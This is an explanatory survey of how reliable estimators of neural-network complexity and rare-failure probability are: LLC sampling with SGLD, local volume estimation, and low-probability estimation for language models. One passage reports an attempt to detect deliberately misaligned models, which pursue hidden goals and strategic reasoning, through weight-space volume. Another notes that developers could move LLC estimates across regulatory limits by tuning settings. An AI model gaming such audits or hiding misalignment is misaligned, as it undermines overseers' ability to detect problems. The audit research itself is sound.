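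Even a sampler that passes this test may not work on a language model. Hitchcock and Hoogland note that in deep linear networks the LLC always equals half the number of independent directions that leave the set of perfect solutions, but in other networks it can be lower. The benchmark therefore leaves out some kinds of degeneracy that a language model may have.

They also tried two of the samplers on single *attention heads*, the parts of a language model that move information between words, in a small four-layer model. RMSPropSGLD gave consistent curves over training, but SGLD did not. When the step size was too large, RMSPropSGLD returned an error value, whereas SGLD could return "plausible but inaccurate estimates with no obvious warning sign". Nobody knows the true LLC of these heads, so this experiment can show whether the estimates are consistent but not whether they are accurate. The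 evidence about accuracy comes from the linear networks.

### One network, many estimates

Cullen and colleagues trained a single network and estimated its final LLC repeatedly, changing only γ and the step size. The estimates differed by orders of magnitude and had a log-linear relation to γ, although the estimate shouldn't depend on γ in the limit that Watanabe's theorem describes.

This limited what Cullen and colleagues could test. They had derived λ = ½K(3p − 1) for their networks, where K is the number of hidden units and p is the modulus. Each hidden unit has 3p weights, but one direction does not count toward λ because scaling up the unit's input weights and scaling down its output weights to match leaves the function unchanged. For p = 53 and K = 1,024, the formula gives 80,896. The estimates rose linearly with both K and p, but they would also have done so if the sampler had multiplied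 every value by ten. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that exact comparisons between predicted and estimated values are difficult.

Researchers also change the sampler's settings from one experiment to the next. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) uses step sizes from 0.0005 to 0.003, γ of 1 or 5, and chains of 400 to 2,000 steps across its three experiments. Its stated reason for tuning is numerical stability, an internal diagnostic, but a stable chain can still give an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten. Because the settings differ, readers also can't compare LLC values between these experiments.

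Urdshals and colleagues, from the research group Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute, acknowledge that their estimates may be systematically biased, that SGLD's theoretical status is unclear for neural networks, and that the estimates change with β although in principle they shouldn't. The only theoretically justified value of β, 1/log n, didn't give stable estimates in their models.

They therefore looked for an independent check. They stored the weights of models from Pythia, a family of open language models with published checkpoints, with less and less precision until the loss had risen by a fixed amount. Models with a higher estimated LLC could be compressed less. Over much of training, the relation was nearly linear, with R² of at least 0.98 after they left out some checkpoints.

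This is better evidence than a plausible-looking curve, but it has two weaknesses. The estimated LLC mostly rises during training, and plotting compressibility against the training step gives similar curves, so part of the agreement may come from a shared trend. Rounding the weights is also similar to adding noise to them, so the agreement could show that SGLD measures how well a network tolerates changes to its weights, which is useful to know but isn't necessarily λ.

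### What the chains did in Pythia-1B

The closest examination of SGLD in a language model is Ji, Wang and Sun's *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026). They gave Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter model, strings of nested brackets to complete. At all 154 checkpoints, they estimated LLCs for the model's 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 larger processing blocks called MLPs), for whole layers and for the full model. They then checked where the SGLD chains had moved in parameter space.

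For a head, the sampler ran 160 updates with a step size of 0.000025. Noise alone moves each weight by about √(160 × 0.000025), or 0.063, which is more than twice the size of a typical weight. The pull back to the starting point was negligible because γ was only 0.012.

Ji and colleagues measured this directly for five components and the full model at four checkpoints, running two chains for each of the 24 conditions. The chains ended at a median distance of 4.8 times the typical weight size. In a typical update, the noise was about 100,000 times as large as the loss gradient. None of the 48 chains ended inside the region where the model's predictions stay essentially the same, which is the kind of neighbourhood the LLC is supposed to describe.

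At the final checkpoint, the full model's loss on closing brackets was 1.38 before sampling and averaged 10.56 along the chain. A model guessing uniformly among all 50,304 tokens in its vocabulary would have a loss of 10.83, so the chain was mostly visiting broken models. When Ji and colleagues removed the loss gradient and reused the same noise, the average was 11.59. The gradient therefore had some effect, but most of the increase in loss came from noise.

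They had chosen these settings themselves, so they repeated the test with the settings from the standard software for LLC estimation, including γ = 100 and nβ = 636, the value that theory recommends for their data. They also tried nβ = 1,700, and step sizes of 0.00001 and 0.0001. Again, no chain ended inside the region. The weights typically moved by three times their own size at the smaller step size and by nearly seven times at the larger one, where the chains for the full model and the MLPs diverged.

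The estimate was negative in 21 to 24 of the 24 conditions. The medians at the smaller step size were −172 for nβ = 636 and −544 for nβ = 1,700. An LLC can't be negative, because the volume of acceptable settings can't grow when the tolerance shrinks.

The values are negative because Pythia-1B is only moderately good at completing brackets, so its parameters aren't at a minimum of the loss on this task. With nβ in the hundreds, the gradient was still much weaker than the noise, but it pushed consistently in one direction and in effect trained the model on the test strings. In the full model, the loss fell from 1.38 to 0.81, and multiplying this change of −0.57 by 636 gives about −360. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the estimate has to be positive at a true minimum. A negative value therefore means that at least one assumption has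 failed.

A larger γ can keep the chains in the region, but they then sample little besides the localisation term, or *prior*. Ji and colleagues calculate that keeping a chain within 5 percent of the typical weight size requires a γ of about 700,000. When they tried γ = 1,000,000 with a tiny step size, all 48 chains stayed in the region and the full model's loss rose only to 1.41. But the pull was so strong that the loss had almost no influence on where the chains went.

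By the Gaussian formula, when γ is much larger than nβh, each direction contributes about nβh/(2γ). The estimate from such a chain is therefore approximately the network's total curvature multiplied by a constant that the analyst chose. Total curvature is a legitimate quantity, but other methods need less compute to measure it, and it isn't a count of the directions that matter. One direction of curvature 1,000 has the same total curvature as a thousand directions of curvature 1, but their LLCs are 0.5 and 500 respectively.

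These results come from one model, one narrow task and short chains. Urdshals and colleagues used general text, for which Pythia's parameters should be closer to a minimum, so their estimates needn't go negative. But their chains probably moved far too. For a model of this size they used 100 steps of size 0.00003 with γ = 300. With those settings, noise and pull together would move a weight that doesn't affect the loss by about 0.045, which is again larger than a typical weight.

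### Whether rankings survive

Researchers who use the LLC often reply that they need only relative values. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that they can't calibrate their ResNet estimates and recommend comparing networks that differ in only one respect. Estimates that were always double the true value would still rank networks correctly.

Ji and colleagues report a result that seems to support this. They averaged the loss over all the updates in a chain and over only the last 60. The second average was typically 1.9 times as large, but the two rankings of the 144 components had a median correlation of 0.994. Both averages come from the same chains, and most of a head's last 60 updates look like a continuation of its first 100. The correlation is therefore evidence that the ranking doesn't depend much on the averaging rule, but not that another step size or another γ would give the same ranking,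 or that the ranking is right. In 90 percent of cases the loss was still rising during the last 60 updates, so the chains hadn't settled.

Another reason to doubt the ranking is that SGLD adds noise of the same absolute size to every weight, which disrupts components with small weights more. Ji and colleagues compared the SGLD values with how well they could read the position of the last unmatched bracket from the model's internal state. After they removed the trend over training and the effect of the model's overall loss, the median correlation was 0.61. When they also controlled for the size of each component's weights, it dropped to 0.46, so part of what looked like learning was a change in weight size.

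Another of their results is more worrying for an auditor looking for stages in training. The SGLD values had a correlation of 0.75 with this measure of learning over all 154 checkpoints, but the correlation was 0.05 for changes from one checkpoint to the next. The values followed the slow trend but gave almost no information about when the model learned something.

As Cullen and colleagues stress, any comparison requires fixed settings, but the bias can still differ between networks. In the seven-direction example, identical settings gave estimates of 3.56 for one network and 7.1 for another with the same true LLC. Comparing models of different sizes is harder still, because analysts have to change the settings. Urdshals and colleagues used a step size of 0.001 for their smallest model and 0.000003 for their largest.

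Reliable sampling can produce reliable rankings. For the final checkpoint, Ji and colleagues replaced SGLD with a *Metropolis* sampler, which proposes a move, computes the loss on the full data set, and accepts or rejects the move by a rule that guarantees the correct distribution in the long run. They ran four chains for each component and required them to agree, and the chains agreed in all 288 measurements. On a panel of 18 components, doubling or halving the spread of the moves or the inverse temperature left the rankings almost unchanged, with correlations of 0.975 or more.

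The absolute values still changed, almost in proportion to the inverse temperature, so the estimates again mainly measured curvature. At much higher inverse temperatures, where the estimate should settle at a value that doesn't depend on the settings, many chains failed the agreement test. The ranking also depended on how the analysts scaled the parameters. The correlation between a component's estimate and the effect of switching it off was 0.64 with one scaling and 0.86 with another, though the size of the sampler's moves also differed.

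### Better samplers and newer estimators

RMSPropSGLD makes it easier to notice a step size that is too large. Above a certain step size, its estimates jump far beyond the theoretical maximum of d/2, and the loss trace shows large spikes. Hitchcock and Hoogland count this as an advantage, because the analyst can see that the setting is wrong without knowing the true value. AdamSGLD was about as accurate, but it deteriorates gradually and gives no such signal. RMSPropSGLD's failure at large step sizes doesn't, however, reveal a chain that is too short or a γ that is too strong.

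Other researchers have tried to remove settings or inputs from the estimator. In *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss*, Takio and Suzuki (2025) propose a formula that doesn't require the analyst to choose several inverse temperatures. It had less bias and less variance than two older methods in their tests, which used a normal distribution and a mixture of two Poisson distributions. It would still need a sampler for a large network. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* uses the No-U-Turn Sampler, which automatically sets how far to travel before each draw. The analyst still has to choose how large a neighbourhood to explore.

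The standard formula subtracts L(w₀), which makes sense only at a minimum. In *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, Cai (2026) avoids this term by using the variance of the loss along the chain, multiplied by (nβ)². Because each loss value comes from a small batch of data, part of that variance is measurement noise. Cai evaluates the loss several times at each point to estimate the noise, then subtracts it. This correction is unbiased for any given chain.

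The correction made a large difference in five small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. At the 40th pass through the data, noise accounted for 77.5 percent of the uncorrected variance. The uncorrected values fell between the 40th and 100th passes in all five networks, whereas the corrected values reached a low point in mid-training and then rose. Cai repeated the analysis with four strengths of localisation, and the early drop and late rise appeared in 19 of 20 cases. Although four strengths is a small range, testing them supports a claim about the curve's shape much better than a single chosen setting would.

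Cai acknowledges that the correction doesn't fix errors in the sampling itself. The new estimator also hides a problem that the standard one reveals. If the loss is linear with gradient g, the standard estimate is −(nβ)²|g|²/γ, and its negative sign shows that w₀ isn't a minimum. Cai's estimate is +(nβ)²|g|²/γ, which looks like an ordinary measure of complexity.

### Which audit claims remain

An auditor can't defend an absolute LLC value for a language model. If a regulator required developers to report any model with an LLC above some limit, a developer could move a model across that limit by changing γ, and could truthfully say that the chosen value was normal practice. None of the replies solves this problem. Claims that one model is simpler than another of a different size or design are almost as hard to defend, because both the settings and the bias change between the models.

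A claim about a single training run is easier to support. If the estimate drops sharply between two checkpoints, the auditor can repeat it with several step sizes and values of γ, and report the drop only if it appears at every setting. The chains should also have settled, stayed where the model's predictions are preserved, and not improved on the starting loss. If the estimate passes these checks, the auditor has a reason to test the model's behaviour at both checkpoints, but the drop doesn't establish that a new ability appeared. In Pythia-1B, where the chains failed the checks, the changes between checkpoints carried almost no information. An auditor can also defend a ranking of components within one checkpoint if they use a sampler with an acceptance rule and state how they scaled the parameters.

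Strong localisation lowers the estimate, large steps raise it, and a starting point that isn't a minimum can make it negative. The sign of the total error is therefore unknown, so the auditor can't present the estimate as a lower or upper limit. Local volume estimation, which measures the low-loss region directly, is more promising in this respect because its error tends to go in one direction.

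## Measuring parameter-space volume with an estimator that errs low

*Local volume estimation* measures how much of parameter space behaves like a given trained network. The LLC describes how fast a low-loss region shrinks as the tolerance tightens, whereas the local volume is the size of a region at one fixed tolerance. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) improved a method introduced in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (Huang, Emam and colleagues, 2019). The estimates are almost always too low, often by an enormous factor, and are very unlikely to be much too high. An analyst can therefore tune the method without even a rough idea of the true volume.

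### The neighbourhood and its volume

Scherlis and Belrose start from the trained network, which they call the *anchor*, and move its parameters in a straight line until its predictions have changed by a set amount. They measure the change with the *KL divergence*, which is zero when two networks predict the same probabilities and grows as their predictions move apart. In most of their experiments, the cutoff is an average of 0.01 nats (about 0.0144 bits) over held-out examples. The *neighbourhood* is the set of all parameter settings reachable from the anchor in a straight line without crossing the cutoff, a kind of region mathematicians call star-shaped.

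The anchor's divergence from itself is zero, so the anchor is always at a minimum. This avoids the problem that made LLC estimates negative for Pythia-1B.

In two dimensions, we can cut a star-shaped region into thin slices that meet at the anchor. The area of a slice with radius r is proportional to r², so the area of the whole region is π times the average of r² over all directions. In a network with d parameters, the slices become thin cones whose volume is proportional to r^d, and

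V = B × E[r(u)^d]

Here r(u) is the distance from the anchor to the edge in direction u, the average is over random directions, and B is the volume of a ball of radius 1. To get an unbiased estimate of V, the analyst draws random directions, finds each radius by binary search, and averages r^d.

Some neighbourhoods have infinite volume. In a set of images of handwritten digits, Scherlis and Belrose found several pixels that were never used, so the weights attached to them could take any value without changing the predictions. They therefore weight each point by the Gaussian distribution from which the network's initial parameters were drawn. The result is the probability that a random draw from that distribution would land in the neighbourhood. The calculation along each direction becomes an integral instead of r^d, but the argument is otherwise the same.

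### Why almost every estimate is too small

Suppose the neighbourhood is an ellipsoid in 100 dimensions, with 50 axes of length 1 and 50 of length 10, measured from the centre. Its volume is the product of these lengths times the volume of the unit ball, or 10⁵⁰ unit balls.

A typical random direction is an even mixture of short and long axes, so its radius satisfies

1/r² = 0.5/1² + 0.5/10² = 0.505

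This gives r = 1.41 and r¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10¹⁵, which is 35 orders of magnitude too small. The short axes determine the radius because a step in a mixed direction leaves the ellipsoid once it goes too far along a short axis.

The average of r¹⁰⁰ over all directions is still exactly 10⁵⁰. Nearly all of it comes from directions that lie almost entirely along the long axes. The radius in these directions is around 7, so r¹⁰⁰ is near 10⁸⁵, but fewer than one in 10³⁰ random draws produces such a direction. An average over 100 random directions is typically about 10²², and an average over a million is about 10²⁹.

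This is hard to detect from the scatter. About two thirds of single directions give a value between 10¹² and 10¹⁸, so an analyst might guess that the answer is uncertain by a few orders of magnitude. Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015), in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo*, warn that unbiasedness can mislead in this kind of problem, as it would with the earlier estimator that returned 0 in 999 of 1,000 runs.

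With numbers this large, people report the logarithm, which does have a bias. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the logarithms can't exceed the logarithm of the average, so the bias is downward whatever the shape of the region. The analyst knows the sign of the bias but has no bound on its size, which is one of the grades of knowledge set out earlier. For real networks, Scherlis and Belrose conclude that the older method underestimates the volume by millions of orders of magnitude.

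### A limit on overestimates

Knowing the sign of an average error doesn't rule out a large overestimate in a single run. For that, Scherlis and Belrose use *Markov's inequality*, which applies to any quantity that is never negative. Suppose the estimate is at least c times the true volume V in a share p of all possible runs. Those runs alone contribute at least p × cV to the average, and the other runs can't contribute less than zero. Since the average is V, p × cV can't be more than V, and so

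p ≤ 1/c

The chance of overestimating the volume by a factor of 1,000 or more is therefore at most one in 1,000. If an analyst averages over 100 directions of the ellipsoid and gets 10²², they can divide by 1,000 and state with 99.9 percent confidence that the volume is at least 10¹⁹.

The inequality holds for any number of directions, even one. *Studies in Lower Bounding Probability of Evidence using the Markov Inequality* (Gogate, Bidyuk and Dechter, 2012) uses it for this reason to find lower bounds on very small probabilities. Older methods also limited the size of the error, but they needed roughly 10¹⁹ samples for a probability of 10⁻²⁰. The inequality gives a valid lower bound from a single sample, but doesn't guarantee that the bound is anywhere near the true probability.

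### Stretching the search towards long directions

An analyst who knows roughly which axes are long can draw directions near them more often and correct for doing so. Scherlis and Belrose draw a random unit direction u, multiply it by a matrix P called a *preconditioner*, and measure the radius r in the direction of Pu. Without the Gaussian weighting, the estimate is

V̂ = B × average of (r / |Pu|)^d

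Dividing by the length of Pu compensates for the extra draws in long directions. The estimator remains unbiased as long as P has determinant 1, so it changes shapes but preserves volumes.

In the ellipsoid example, P could stretch the 50 long axes and shrink the 50 short ones to match.

| Stretch of long axes relative to short ones | Typical result (unit balls) |
|---|---|
| 1 (no preconditioner) | 10¹⁵ |
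| 3.2 | 10³⁸ |
| 10 | 10⁵⁰ |
| 32 | 10³⁸ |
| 100 | 10¹⁵ |

At a stretch of 10, the ellipsoid becomes a ball in the new coordinates, and every direction gives exactly 10⁵⁰. Stretching too little or too much gives a lower result.

An analyst who didn't know the true volume could still pick the right row. None of the five results is likely to be much too high, so when two of them differ by 12 or 23 orders of magnitude, the lower one must be too low. The largest result is therefore the most accurate, though this may not hold for results within a few orders of magnitude of each other. Choosing this way is still tuning, but the rule doesn't depend on what the analyst expects, so an analyst who expected 10³⁸ couldn't justify stopping there.

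### The price of taking the largest result

Choosing the largest of several estimates does make an overestimate more likely. If the analyst tries k preconditioners, each estimate has a chance of at most 1/c of being c times too high, so the chance that at least one of them is too high by that factor is at most

k/c

This doesn't require the estimates to be independent. For 20 preconditioners and a 1 percent risk, the analyst needs c = 2,000 and so divides the largest estimate by 2,000 instead of 100. Gogate and colleagues derive a slightly sharper version for independent samples, which gives 1,990.

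In the ellipsoid example, trying 20 preconditioners instead of one requires a correction of 1.3 orders of magnitude but can improve the estimate by 35. Even a search through a million preconditioners would require a correction of only six orders of magnitude, which is negligible compared with errors of thousands or millions of orders of magnitude. The analyst has to count every preconditioner they tried, including those they discarded. They can avoid the correction by choosing a preconditioner on one set of directions and making the final estimate on a new set, just as an auditor should measure a judge's error rates on labels not used to choose its prompt.

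The guarantee depends on several conditions, including that the determinant of P is fixed. If an analyst halves every entry of P in 100 dimensions, the directions stay the same but each length |Pu| is halved, so the estimate rises by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. An analyst who looked for the largest estimate without fixing the determinant would mistake this increase for an improvement.

The analyst must also choose P independently of the directions on which they use it. Suppose the neighbourhood is a 100-dimensional ball, and the analyst draws one direction before choosing P. They could then pick a P that shrinks this direction to a tenth and slightly stretches the other 99 to keep the determinant at 1. The estimate for that direction would be 10¹⁰⁰ times the true volume. The k/c bound covers a list of preconditioners fixed in advance, even if the analyst tests them all on the same directions.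 If earlier results guide the choice of the next preconditioner, each trial needs fresh directions.

Finally, every estimate must be of the same region. The cutoff, the held-out examples and the Gaussian distribution are all part of the estimand, so the analyst can't choose them to get a larger result. If the divergence rises above the cutoff, falls below it and rises above it again, the binary search may find the second upward crossing, and the estimate is then of a region other than the star-shaped one.

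### What Scherlis and Belrose measured

They tested the method on three networks:

- a small network with 4,810 parameters that recognises handwritten digits
- a version of ConvNeXt Atto, an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters
- Pythia 31M, a small relative of the Pythia models in the LLC experiments

Scherlis and Belrose compared five preconditioners on the digit network, using 3,000 directions for each. The preconditioners differ in how they estimate which directions are flat. One uses the full Hessian, the matrix that describes how the divergence curves in every direction. Two use only its diagonal, exact or approximated, which gives one curvature per parameter. The other two use the running averages of the gradient and of its square that Adam, a common training algorithm, keeps for each parameter. Each preconditioner also includes a small constant that limits how far it can stretch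 a flat direction, and they chose the constant that gave the largest volume.

If the neighbourhood were a perfect ellipsoid, preconditioning with the full Hessian would give its exact volume. On the digit network, the full Hessian did hardly better than no preconditioner, while both diagonal versions and Adam's squared gradients did much better. This surprised Scherlis and Belrose, who could only suggest that the flattest directions near the anchor may not quite line up with the longest directions of the whole neighbourhood. If they had chosen the preconditioner that theory favoured, they would have reported a worse estimate.

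Adam's squared gradients were also practical for the larger networks, because the training run had already computed them. Using them as a preconditioner on Pythia 31M and ConvNeXt raised the estimates several standard deviations above most of the single-direction results without it, so more directions alone would probably not have produced estimates as high.

For Pythia 31M, the estimated probability of drawing an equivalent network at random is one in a number with about 360 million zeros, or about 39 bits of information per parameter. Developers usually store a parameter in 16 or 32 bits, which suggests that the true probability may be much higher. Part of the excess could also come from trained weights that lie far in the tails of the starting distribution.

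The estimated volume of Pythia 31M fell throughout training, rapidly at first and then smoothly, as one would expect if a network becomes more complex as it learns.

Scherlis and Belrose also trained a "poisoned" ConvNeXt, using an extra loss term to push it toward wrong answers on a separate set of images. It still fitted its training data but did worse on new images. At the end of training, its estimated volume was smaller than the normal network's, with or without the preconditioner. For much of training, however, the estimate was larger than the normal network's, until the poisoned network started to overfit after about 30,000 steps.

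When Scherlis and Belrose varied the cutoff, they found a probable error in their estimates. The exponent that relates volume to the cutoff corresponds to the local learning coefficient (LLC). For Pythia 31M it was close to d/2, as if the network had no degeneracy, whereas researchers who estimate the LLC usually find much lower values. Scherlis and Belrose suspect their own method, because a small sample of directions barely reflects the very flat ones unless the preconditioner corrects for them. With an exponent of d/2, raising the cutoff tenfold would increase the estimated volume of Pythia 31M by about 15 million orders of magnitude.

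### No limit on the shortfall

The preconditioned estimates are more accurate than the older ones, but Scherlis and Belrose acknowledge that they don't know how close the new estimates are to the true volume. When a better preconditioner raises the estimate by a million orders of magnitude, the old estimate was at least about that much too low. The remaining error is still unknown, and if no other preconditioner raises the estimate, the analyst may just not have found a better one.

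An upper limit would settle this, but Grosse and colleagues explain that it is harder to get because the analyst has to show that there is no more volume to find, rather than just find some of it. They solved this for a related problem in statistics, estimating the probability of a dataset under a model. When they generated the data from the model themselves, they had an exact random sample from the distribution they would otherwise have had to search for. Running the calculation backwards from that sample gave an upper limit, and with enough computation the two limits nearly met. They knew of no accurate upper limit for real data. An analyst who trains a network has no such sample either, because the anchor comes from training and is not a random draw from its neighbourhood.

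Because the estimator errs low and a large volume means low complexity, an auditor can use the estimate to set an upper limit on a network's complexity, but not a lower one. If the conditions hold, a developer can make a network look simpler only by measuring its volume more accurately, but can make it look more complex by leaving out the preconditioner, which lowers the estimate.

### Comparing two networks

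Researchers mostly use local volume to compare networks, but the guarantee that the estimator errs low doesn't cover comparisons. In 100 dimensions, a ball of radius 2 has a volume of 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) unit balls, and every direction gives exactly that value. The ellipsoid's true volume is 10⁵⁰, but an average over 100 directions gives about 10²². The analyst would conclude that the ball is eight orders of magnitude larger than the ellipsoid, although it is actually 20 orders of magnitude smaller. To show that one network has the larger volume, the analyst needs a lower limit on its volume and an upper limit on the other's.

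Huang and colleagues compared networks that read house numbers from photographs. Two networks were perfect on the training data, but one got 97.1 percent of new images right and the other, which had been poisoned, got 28.2 percent. Using 3,000 directions and no preconditioner, they estimated that the volumes around good networks were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than those around bad ones. However, the method's error can be larger than this difference.

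*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) defends such comparisons. It acknowledges that the absolute values almost always rise when more directions are added, and that one lucky direction can make a small region look large. But it argues that these errors don't matter if the networks differ by more than the errors do, as they appear to in its experiments. The trends were also the same with 50 directions as with 500. This is good evidence that they didn't come from a lucky direction, but only weak evidence that the shortfalls were equal, because 500 directions would miss the same long axes as 50.

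A comparison is more convincing if it holds when the preconditioner changes, as the one between the normal and poisoned ConvNeXt did. But without a preconditioner, the estimate for the normal network depended almost entirely on one unusually long direction. In Pythia 31M, the estimates with and without a preconditioner followed parallel trends over training. This suggests that the gap between the two methods is fairly constant, but both could still be missing the same long directions, and missing more of them at some checkpoints than at others.

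### Whether the volume is useful to an auditor

Even an exact volume would describe only one region, which may not be the one the auditor needs to know about. The neighbourhood leaves out networks that behave the same way but lie elsewhere in parameter space. It also depends on the held-out examples. For Pythia 31M, these were 20 text passages totalling 10,926 tokens, so a change that affected only the model's answers to dangerous requests might go undetected.

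Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, measure a different volume. They consider all the settings of a network, anywhere in parameter space, that fit the training data perfectly, and estimate how many reach each level of accuracy on new data. This lets them test the *volume hypothesis*, the idea that trained networks do well on new data because good solutions take up far more of parameter space than bad ones. Measuring a star-shaped neighbourhood around one network can't test this hypothesis, because the neighbourhood leaves out most of the solutions. They used small image classifiers with weights of +1 or −1, trained on 30, 300 or 600 images. The advantage of ordinary training over random sampling generally shrank as the number of training images grew.

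A large volume isn't a sign of a good network either. Fan and colleagues trained networks on small and large amounts of data, then measured every network's volume using the loss on the small dataset. For image classifiers, the networks trained on little data had larger volumes but did much worse on new images. In the poisoning experiments, however, the better networks had the larger volumes. An auditor therefore can't infer quality from volume without knowing how the networks differ.

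Scherlis and Belrose's research group, EleutherAI, tested whether local volume could help find misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend. The group expected misaligned models to have smaller volumes because disturbing the weights would break down hidden strategic reasoning more easily. But on a benchmark of models deliberately trained to be misaligned, those models changed slightly less than the aligned ones on average, and volume was a mediocre way to tell the two apart.

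The researchers also used local volume to look for anomalous inputs. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a random anomalous input above a random normal one, so guessing would score 0.5. Treating inputs with small volumes as anomalous scored 0.380, worse than guessing. A more elaborate method based on the same measurements scored 0.572, while the best method that didn't use volume scored 0.762.

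In a separate study of small networks, EleutherAI found that estimated volume didn't predict learning well. Networks with ReLU and GELU activations had similar estimated volumes, but more of the GELU networks grokked. After these results, the group had no plans to continue this line of research. Nobody knows the true volumes of these networks, so the true volumes may be uninformative, or the estimator may have underestimated them by different amounts and hidden a real difference.

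## Choosing which way to err when failures are rare

A model that answers 100 million queries a day and fails on one in 10 million of them will fail about ten times a day. An auditor who tests it on a million randomly chosen queries has a 90 percent chance of seeing no failures. They would then estimate a failure rate of zero and predict no failures, however many queries the model answers. If their estimate were instead ten times too high, they would predict 100 failures a day, and the developer might delay a release or pay for a safeguard it doesn't need. Underestimating and overestimating have different consequences, so the auditor has to decide which error to risk.

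Researchers can test estimators of rare failures more directly than estimators of volume, because they can find the true probability for a small model by running it billions of times. Wu and Hilton (2024) took this approach in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* and called the problem *low-probability estimation*. Their experiments use a harmless stand-in for failure, in which the model predicts one particular token (a word or part of a word) as the next in a text.

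The experiments used language models with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or English words in random order. The true probabilities came from running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. For each combination of model and input kind, the experiments tested up to 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimator was limited to roughly 65,000 model runs, so plain random sampling would usually have missed any given token.

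### Searching for inputs that cause the failure

*Importance sampling* makes failures more common in the sample by drawing inputs from an altered distribution that contains more suspicious ones, then corrects for the change. The auditor weights each failure by the input's probability under the real distribution divided by its probability under the altered one. Inputs that cause no failure count as zero, and the estimate is the average over all samples.

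Suppose a model fails on every query that contains a certain word and on no others, and the word appears in one query in 10 million. The auditor puts the word in half of the test queries, so each failure gets a weight of 10⁻⁷/0.5, or 2 × 10⁻⁷. In 1,000 tests the model fails about 500 times, so the total weight of the failures divided by 1,000 is about 10⁻⁷, the true failure rate.

Now suppose a second, equally rare word also causes failures, but the auditor's search missed it, and it appears in only one in a billion of the altered queries. The true rate is now 2 × 10⁻⁷. The second word turns up in only about one in a million audits of 1,000 tests. When it does, its weight of 100 raises the estimate to 0.1. Otherwise, the auditor still reports 10⁻⁷. The average over all possible audits is right, but nearly every audit gives half the true rate. If the search misses both words, nearly every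 audit reports zero.

As with the volume estimator, Markov's inequality implies that large overestimates are unlikely. But underestimates are usually more dangerous for an auditor worried about failures.

Wu and Hilton tried two search methods. The first calculates how strongly each token pushes the model towards the target output, then makes the helpful tokens more common at each position separately. The second changes one token at a time and uses a Metropolis rule to accept or reject each change, so it can also find tokens that work only in combination. Both methods returned zero for many of the rarest targets.

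A search can also be hopeless when the probability is easy to estimate. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that turns any input into a random-looking code. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is infeasible, but an auditor can estimate that code's probability by treating all codes as equally likely.

### Recombining internal activations

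*Quadratic logit decomposition* (QLD) avoids the search by working with the model's *activations*, the numbers that it computes internally. Wu and Hilton proposed it along with the importance samplers. It has five steps:

1. Run the model on about 65,000 random inputs and record the final activations for each, a vector of 512 numbers from which the model calculates a score for every token.
2. Rescale the vectors so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
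3. Find the shortest vector that would make the model output the target token, and note its direction.
4. Split every recorded vector into a part along that direction and a remainder.
5. Combine each of the 65,000 first parts with each of the 65,000 remainders, and report the share of these combinations that would produce the target.

The last step turns 65,000 samples into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones, and a shortcut based on sorting avoids checking them one by one. The combinations are realistic only if the two parts are independent, but the rescaling guarantees only that they are uncorrelated.

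Suppose each part is usually 0 but takes an extreme value, +10 or −10 with equal chance, on one input in 1,000. The target appears only when both parts are +10. QLD estimates the probability as (1/2,000)², or one in 4 million. If the extremes never occur on the same input, the true probability is zero and QLD overestimates it. If they always occur together, with independent signs, the true probability is one in 4,000 and QLD underestimates it by a factor of 1,000. The parts are uncorrelated in both cases, so theory alone doesn't establish whether QLD overestimates or underestimates.

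In experiments, QLD mostly overestimates. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that it overestimated most for the rarest tokens. More data wouldn't solve this. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD far more samples, its accuracy improved and then levelled off, which suggests that the false assumption of independence causes much of the error.

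### Approaching the failure in stages

Parulekar and Liu proposed another method that uses activations, based on *adaptive multilevel splitting*. It estimates a series of moderate probabilities and multiplies them to get a tiny one.

The method starts with 2,000 activation vectors from ordinary inputs. For each, it calculates the margin by which the target token's score exceeds the highest score of any other token. The margin is negative at first because some other token scores higher. The method sets a threshold at the 60th percentile of the margins, discards the vectors below it, and copies the remaining 40 percent until there are 2,000 again. It then moves every vector by up to 900 small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it back below the threshold. It then sets a higher threshold and repeats these steps until the threshold reaches zero, above which the target token has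 the highest score.

Each full round multiplies the estimate by 0.4. After 17 rounds it is 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, and if 58 percent of the vectors pass the final threshold, the final estimate is 10⁻⁷. Random sampling would need tens of millions of runs to measure a probability that small.

The random steps have to follow the distribution of real activations, which nobody knows exactly. Parulekar and Liu approximate it with a *Student-t distribution*, a bell curve with heavier tails. A setting called the degrees of freedom, which they set to 5, controls how heavy the tails are. In theory the method gives an unbiased estimate of the probability under the fitted distribution, but that can differ from the probability under real inputs. Some of the vectors it reaches may not correspond to any possible text, a problem that QLD shares. When an importance sampler finds a failure, it at least produces an input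 that the auditor can show to the developer.

Parulekar and Liu chose the type of distribution using tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000, which ordinary sampling can measure. This is sound tuning against reference cases, but the choice then has to work for much rarer tokens. They checked this on 12 hard tokens with hexadecimal inputs, counting the estimates that were at least 1,000 times too low:

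| Degrees of freedom | Estimates at least 1,000 times too low |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0 of 12 |
| 5 (the setting used) | 1 of 12 |
| 10 | 6 of 12 |
| Unlimited (an ordinary bell curve) | 11 of 12 |

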